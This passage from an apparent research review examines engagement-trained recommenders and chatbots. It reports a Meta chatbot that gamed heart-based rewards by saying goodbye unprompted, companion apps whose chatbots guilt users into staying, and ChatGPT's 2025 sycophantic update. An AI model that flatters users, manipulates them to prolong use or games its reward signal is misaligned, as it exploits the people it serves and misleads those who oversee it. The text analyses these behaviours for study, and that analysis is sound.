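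Chen, Nyhan and colleagues counted a rabbit hole only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and subscribed to no channels of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of video visits. They call the figure a lower bound, and 3% of American adults would still be several million people. Subscribing to a channel also doesn't prove that someone found it independently, because they may have subscribed years earlier after following a recommendation. The researchers also raise the possibility that the most susceptible people had become radicalised before 2019.

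Neither browsing records nor bots that only click on recommendations show what a person would have watched otherwise. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with bots that copied real people's viewing. For each of 125 viewing histories, most of them from consumers of far-right content, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations: one took the top suggestion beside the video, one took a random suggestion from the same list, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

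On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a moderate person had watched. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

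This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 generally pulled partisan viewers towards more extreme videos, although the audit covered only desktop viewing and its bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. It is much weaker evidence about influence incentives, because a bot has no opinions to change. The audit measured which videos YouTube offered to a viewer with a given history. It treated that history as the viewer's preference, although earlier recommendations may have helped to form it. Exposure to moderate videos would not rule out user tampering either. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommender polarised right-wing users by showing them left-wing articles, which would count as moderation in an audit of this kind. This strategy would require a later swing back to partisan content, which the YouTube bots did not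 show, at least within 60 videos.

The audits also do not establish that YouTube was using a learner with a long enough horizon for the argument to apply. The version its engineers described in 2018 counted rewards over only four to ten hours. Kuaishou's system, which trained on return visits, is closer to the worked example, but its published test measured how often people came back, not whether their tastes had changed. The experiment on X found lasting changes in whom people followed, which shows that a feed can alter its users but not that its training favoured doing so. A direct test would randomly assign people to a short-horizon or long-horizon recommender for several months, then give everyone the same feed and compare what they choose.

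## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes its own replies, so training on users' reactions can change its tone, how often it asks questions and how it says goodbye. Chai and Meta have both published accounts of chatbots trained this way, including results from tests on live users.

### Chai's choice among drafts

Chai runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used people's behaviour to keep them talking. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open language model that is tiny by today's standards. Chai had trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

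Few users rate individual replies, so the engineers took most of their labels from what users did after each reply. One kind of label marked a reply as a success if the user then sent at least one more message, or at least two in later versions. Another marked it as a success unless the user pressed the button for a different reply. The engineers trained a reward model on millions of logged examples to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot produced four drafts, and the app displayed the one that the reward model scored highest.

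This procedure has a limited effect because it leaves the chatbot unchanged. Choosing the best of four drafts makes any given reply at most four times as likely as before. If half of a chatbot's drafts are flattering and the reward model always scores flattery higher, about 94% of the displayed replies will be flattering, because only one in 16 sets of four drafts contains no flattering one. But if one draft in 1,000 is flattering, the share rises only to 0.4%. Retraining does not have this limit, and in the worked example with a KL coefficient of 0.002, it raised the same rare behaviour to 13%.

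The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, but these figures do not belong to the same test. With 12 million training examples, a reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 51%. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four added another 14%, and the two gains together would come to roughly 70%. The retention figure comes from a 30-day test on new users, which compared three smaller reward models with the plain chatbot:

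| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention gains are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on the thirtieth day, a 30% gain raises that number to 13.

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, so a company that judged its chatbot by conversation length alone would have picked the version that brought back the fewest people of the three. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, while the one between the last two may not be. People can keep writing for reasons other than enjoyment, such as correcting a misunderstanding or answering a question the chatbot added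 to its reply, whereas asking for a different reply is clearly a complaint.

Low star ratings also appeared to be more informative than high ones. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the most popular ones. Parts of their paper are unfinished, with "X%" in place of a result, but the main tests were large and randomised.

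### Meta's training on hearts

Meta went further and retrained the chatbot itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies.

The team chose hearts because they are unambiguous, numerous enough at Meta's scale, and associated with later use. Among new users, those who hearted a share of replies ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. The association may not be causal, since cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Even if the relationship were causal and held for small changes, raising the rate from 0.10%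 to 0.13% would raise the odds of a return by only about 0.02%.

The engineers collected a million replies, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a small model from Meta's Llama family of language models to predict which ones did. They then tested its predictions on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. Across these versions, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests.

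Finally, they trained a much larger Llama model on three rewards. A helpfulness model, based on annotators' choices, had a weight of 0.7, and a safety model had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions of the chatbot. At each training step the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

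| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well beyond what chance would explain. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The test assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to groups, and many users presumably sent several prompts.

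Han and colleagues give the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages are a poor fit for Bradley-Terry scores, where only differences matter. By the formula, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 52% of the time with a gap of 0.07, and about 56% of the time with a gap of 0.25. The chatbot with the heavier weight on hearts was therefore noticeably less helpful by the annotators' standards, though it would still have won many comparisons.

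The tone changed most. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The original's reply and a higher-scoring reply both offered to talk about it, but the original's ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one ended with encouragement and a list of resources.

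The heart model was poor at distinguishing accurate from inaccurate replies, so it could do little to reward accuracy. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. The engineers tried to filter these cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### Why a chatbot learned to say goodbye

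The version with a weight of 0.3 wrote "bye" four times as often as the original. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The heart model learned this association, and training then made farewells more common even when nobody was leaving. The chatbot answered one user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. In another conversation, a user typed gibberish several times in a row and got a farewell each time.

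A user who has just been wished a good day has less reason to write again, so this hack may shorten conversations. The training does not penalise this, because it scores each reply separately. For example, if a conversation would normally run to ten replies, each with a 0.1% chance of a heart, the expected number of hearts is 0.01. If the chatbot instead says goodbye in its first reply, doubling the chance of a heart to 0.2%, and the user leaves, the expected number falls by four fifths, to 0.002. Meta's A/B test measured hearts per reply, so it would have recorded this as an improvement.

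Han and colleagues suspect that the farewells reduced engagement for Meta in the long run, but they do not report measuring this. A longer horizon would help here, as it does with clickbait, because a learner that also counted the hearts on later replies would receive less reward if it ended the conversation early.

However, farewells explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. Their share of replies rose by about two percentage points. If a farewell is twice as likely to get a heart as an average reply, the extra farewells would add only about 2% to the total. The rest of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as a hack. Users may like a chatbot that is nicer to them, or they may just be returning a friendly gesture.

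The engineers saw no repeated goodbyes at a weight of 0.1 and considered that version better balanced. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user is plainly leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's other published system, CharacterFlywheel, had engagement as its stated goal. It is the process behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues took it through 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

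Each round began with conversations from the previous version. The engineers filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and capped each character at 3% of the data so that a few popular characters could not dominate. Paid annotators then picked the more engaging reply from each pair. Some judged stored conversations, while others chatted with the characters themselves. The engineers trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the main reward in training, with users' reactions playing a smaller part.

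The engineers first used the preference model for *rejection sampling*. They generated several replies to each of a large number of real messages, kept the best one if its score was high enough, and trained the chatbot to imitate it. Later they used the same scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A one-week A/B test of each candidate version, with about 10% of users per group, measured *breadth* and *depth*. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the product, and depth is the total amount of engagement among people who engaged at all.

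The table compares each of the eight versions after launch with the chatbot then in use. The last two columns show how often the preference model scored the new version's replies higher, on messages from the public and on messages from Meta's internal testing. Asterisks mark changes that could be due to chance.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Wins on public messages | Wins on internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
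| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as seven of eight versions raising engagement. That is correct when engagement is measured by depth, though two of the seven increases could be due to chance.

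The table gives only weak support for the 65% warning limit that the team adopted after version 12 failed, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it and were among the most successful. The last column sets version 12 apart. Its replies lost to its predecessor's on internal messages but won easily on public ones, so it had apparently learned to satisfy the preference model on only one kind of conversation. A gap between the two scores looks like a better warning than a high score alone, though the evidence is a single failure. The team now watches for both.

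Some of the gains also had little to do with rewards. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and in a separate test these raised breadth by 1.7%, which accounts for all of that version's gain. In version 10 the chatbot began to offer pictures unasked, and according to the report this was the main reason engagement rose. Over the first eight versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from around 27% to 6%, and people may well use a product more because it does what they asked. But the chatbot became worse at other things. Version 7 solved 67% of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 86% for the Llama model it started from.

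### Four faults in users' signals

In CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues had hoped to make more use of what people did in the app. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation mostly matched annotators' judgements of which chatbot version was better. But the team found four biases that made the predictions unsafe to use directly as a reward.

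Users often didn't give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, which made long answers look better than questions. They tended to give one at the end of a conversation, which made thanks and flattery look good. OpenAI had also encountered problems with the thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

The other two biases arise because a thumbs-up depends on more than the reply it is attached to. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone. In reinforcement learning this effect would partly cancel out, because replies to the same message share the same history and are compared with one another. It would not cancel out if a reply could turn the conversation into a kind that gets more approval, for example by making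 it romantic.

The models also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages. If a user has been delighted for ten minutes, the next reply will probably get a thumbs-up however ordinary it is. Predicting that thumbs-up accurately does little to help choose which reply to write. Reactions from ordinary use generally have this problem, because each reply comes from a different conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much it matters by discarding one reply from each pair in a public set of paired comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies. But annotators had judged those replies with care, so the test doesn't show how well training would work on less careful reactions, such as a heart tapped because the user is leaving.

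After version 12 failed, the CharacterFlywheel team used only the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and only as extra scores in rejection sampling. Like Chai's method, this selects among replies the chatbot already writes, which limits how much training can amplify a fault in the signal.

Meta's two teams reached different conclusions about the same kind of data. One put hearts directly into the reward at a low weight, and the other kept all such signals out of it. Users' reactions still play a part in both approaches. CharacterFlywheel's annotators chose the more engaging reply, and the engineers used A/B tests on engagement to decide which versions and training methods to keep. This selection can favour behaviour that isn't part of any reward. It also works on a short timescale, so a one-week test would have missed most of the gain that Kuaishou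 saw between days 80 and 100.

### Retraining on live responses

In one comparison, CharacterFlywheel's engineers trained two copies of the chatbot from the same starting point, one on messages sent to the latest version and the other on messages sent to earlier versions. The copy trained on newer messages had 10.6% more engagement depth. This gives companies a reason to shorten the training cycle, and the coding company Cursor has shortened its cycle to about five hours.

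Jackson and colleagues explain why Cursor trains its Composer agent on real use at all. Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which copy a computer well. The person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on live responses avoids the need to, but the signal is noisy and each update needs a very large batch of conversations. Cursor published these results from A/B tests on Composer 1.5 in March 2026:

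| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The first of these measures is closer to what users want than a heart is. An edit that stays in the code has usually survived some later work, whereas users give a heart to a reply they have only just read. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret, because the new version was also faster. When Chai delayed its chatbot's replies by one second and changed nothing else, conversations became 3% shorter.

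The quality of a live signal also depends on small choices in how a company records it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source experiment with Continue, a code editor plugin. The experiment needs no reward model, because the reward is positive when the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. If the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds, or edits something else, the program records a rejection. When someone takes 12 seconds to check a long suggestion, finds it correct and accepts it, the program has already recorded a rejection. Training on this signal could push a policy towards suggestions that people can approve at a glance.

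Cursor expects this to become easier as agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but they will be judging finished work. Companion chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because their conversations produce nothing that anyone can check afterwards.

### Heavy use and loneliness

None of these tests measured whether people were better off for using the product more. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closer to measuring this in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional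 dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, reported more problematic use and spent less time with others, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so something else could explain the link. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and 28 minutes a day for the heaviest user.

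The random assignment did change how long people talked:

| Version of ChatGPT | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Expressive voice | 6.16 |

When Fang and colleagues compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less dependent on the chatbot. If longer use in itself made people much lonelier, the expressive-voice group should have been lonelier, because it spent extra time with the chatbot. The voice groups' advantages faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people than heavy users of text did.

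The type of voice affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time removes part of the effect that random assignment was meant to measure. The adjusted comparisons show roughly how the versions differ for the same amount of talking time, but not whether a voice that keeps people talking leaves them better or worse off overall.

Participants given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. The researchers suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot more for advice and decisions than for company, though they did not test this. Text conversations contained more emotional content than voice ones, so a more human-sounding product did not necessarily draw out more feeling.

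Average loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether either change would have happened without it. The trial also did not test the effect of training on engagement, because all the versions used the same underlying model and differed in their instructions and in whether people typed or spoke. A stronger test would give some people a chatbot trained to hold their attention and others a chatbot without that training.

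### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

How long people stay after trying to leave is a narrower question and easier to study. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, so people who are more absorbed are also more likely to say goodbye.

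The researchers then audited six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this test 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply tried to use emotion to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
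| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, served as a contrast. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, and describing a physical attempt to stop the person. The category is broad, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. But few people would call it ordinary politeness when one chatbot told the user that it existed solely for them and begged them not to go.

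De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person got either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies taken from the apps. After the neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent another 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed another 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages. The other four replies had smaller effects, but each kept people longer than the neutral goodbye.

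In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply again prolonged the chat. People who got it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye but expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The reply worked as well after five minutes as after 15. In the first experiment, three quarters of those who wrote back to a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. All of these messages would raise the product's measured engagement.

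Even the strongest reply kept people in the chat for less than a minute and a half longer, and the participants were paid volunteers who had only just started using the chatbot. The experiments show that such replies delay an exit, but it remains untested whether they bring people back the next day or create a habit that users would like to cut down.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would feel about the company. The clinging and coercive replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no detectable effect on either response, although it was the most effective at keeping people in the chat. A company that A/B tested the replies would therefore have reason to keep it, and its complaints might not reveal a problem.

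Training on users' reactions may not be why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or other training. A chatbot that has learned from novels and role-play might describe grabbing someone's arm because characters in dramatic scenes do that. Users also wrote many of the characters on these platforms, and may have made some of them possessive on purpose.

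The published training methods offer conflicting clues. Chai's 2023 reward model counted a reply as a success if the user kept writing, so a reply like "one more thing" would score very well. Yet two years later Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five commercial companion apps, though its system may have changed a lot by then. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, learned to do the opposite, saying goodbye to people who had no plans to leave.

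## Flattery in chatbots and how much feedback training causes it

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The update had made the chatbot noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them when it should have corrected or contradicted them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

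### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The reward for a reply already combined several signals, such as whether it was correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

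Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply one point above the frank one. If only one new signal is added, with 15% of the total weight, the frank reply still leads by about 0.1 points. If both are added and each take 15%, the main signal keeps 70% of the weight and the flattering reply leads by 0.09 points.

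OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured what training had just optimised. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

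By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in the deployed model. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch reviews and allowed problems with a model's behaviour or personality to block a release even when the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates.

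The incident does not prove that thumbs-up training makes chatbots flatter people, although it is often cited as proof. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, named several simultaneous changes, and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

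### The case against preference training

Researchers had suspected for some time that training on human approval contributes to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply, and that matching the user's beliefs made a reply more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. If raters reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings should learn to agree with users.

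Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimisation has this effect. For a message that expresses a false belief, training with a KL penalty makes agreement more common if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[e^{\,r/b}\big] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{\,r/b}\big]$$

Here r is the reward and b the KL coefficient. The left side averages over the agreeing replies that the model would have written before training, and the right side over the correcting ones. When b is large, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards. When b is small, a few replies with very high scores can determine whether the condition holds.

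Suppose agreeing replies score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time, while corrections always score 1. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Under gentle optimisation, with b at 10, training lowers the odds of agreement by about 4%. Under strong optimisation, with b at 1, it multiplies those odds by 5.8, because it makes the rare agreeing replies that score 5 much more likely. The same reward model can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on the strength of optimisation.

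Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = b\,\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}[e^{\,r/b}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[e^{\,r/b}]}$$

or zero if this is negative. In the example with b at 1, it is 1.76. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to the result of ordinary training. To apply it, a company needs a program that recognises agreement, including agreement that a reply only implies, and training could exploit that program's mistakes. The researchers have not tested their version, although earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar score when choosing among several replies.

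The correction also uses the starting model as its standard. If that model already endorses many false beliefs, the corrected model can endorse them just as often.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. *Pre-training* teaches a network to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which produces a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers to instructions. Next comes *preference tuning*, which uses pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Developers either train a reward model on the pairs and use its scores to train the chatbot, or train the chatbot on the pairs directly, most commonly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

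Most studies of sycophancy test only the finished model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with released versions from every training stage. One test used increasingly forceful rebuttals to challenge correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. Another counted how often the model sided with a user who had described their views. A third scored replies to personal questions for excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

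| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
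| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On personal advice, the big increase came from SFT. The largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came in the last stage of training, which used rewards that a program can verify and that didn't depend on anyone's approval.

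The 92% figure slightly understates the role of preference tuning, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50% on the opinion test. Counting only the score above 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy after SFT. Preference tuning also increased OLMo 3's score on all three tests.

Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each network's internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the top examples often contained cheerful words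 such as "glad", so the measure may partly detect a friendly tone. In all three cases the preferred replies also scored higher than the rejected ones, which suggests that preference tuning contributed too.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

These results seem to contradict several earlier studies, which traced sycophancy to different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies measured two different behaviours. The team tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer.

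In one set of tests, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Base models already shifted towards the claimed answer, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training changed the size of these shifts much more than their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons, covering ten pairs of claims across models and datasets, the claim that shifted the base model more also shifted the finished model more. Some of the effect has little to do with deference, since a sentence that merely mentioned option B produced at least half the shift that the professor's opinion did.

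In the other set, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even among answers given with equal confidence. This effect was already present after SFT. Preference tuning then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developer of OLMo 3.

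When the user named a different answer, most of the finished models switched to it, almost regardless of how certain they had been. OLMo 2 switched on every question it had been most certain about. Qwen2.5 was the exception and kept about three quarters of its most certain answers, so a chatbot can learn to follow instructions without learning to switch so readily.

Yao and colleagues also show why the share of changed answers can be misleading. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%, odds of 2 to 1. A user's suggestion that triples the odds of the wrong answer will change the model's choice. If later training raises the right answer to 95% and lowers the wrong one to 2%, the same suggestion can triple those odds again without changing the choice. The model then looks less sycophantic, although the user's opinion influences it just as much. Training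 did make the models much firmer in their answers, which may partly explain why Yang and colleagues' scores for rebuttals fell from the base models to the SFT models.

The two teams still disagree about base models, which gave way to rebuttals 59–78% of the time in one study and seldom gave way in the other. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included arguments and citations, while the objection in the other study gave no reason. Base models are also hard to test in conversation because they tend to continue the text in unexpected ways. Differences between studies are common in this field. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, and none of the studies they reviewed checked whether people found the replies sycophantic.

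### Whose preferences?

AI models supplied the preferences for at least two of the three models studied in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, although the title seems to imply that human raters are not at fault. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, nobody judged the replies, and the developers treated a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged nearly all the rest, and a GPT model also judged Tülu 3's pairs.

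Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference tuning on OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They took 1,000 questions that every model answered correctly and challenged the answers with 11 short objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues used stronger rebuttals, and the model already gave way to them 60% of the time before preference tuning, which may have hidden the effect of preference tuning.

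The increase came from the pair of models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 only on pairs of replies from these two models, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's replies counted as better, it gave way 0.6% of the time. Across 15 other training runs, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. Tülu 3 had become slightly less sycophantic in its original preference tuning, but it became more than twice as sycophantic when the researchers retrained it on pairs of replies from the two Qwen models.

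The training pairs showed no visible preference for agreement. About 6% of both the preferred and the rejected replies agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the model's sycophancy did not change it. Preference tuning can therefore make a model sycophantic even without a visible preference for agreement in the data, because the model learns a general difference between the writer of the preferred replies and the writer of the rejected ones.

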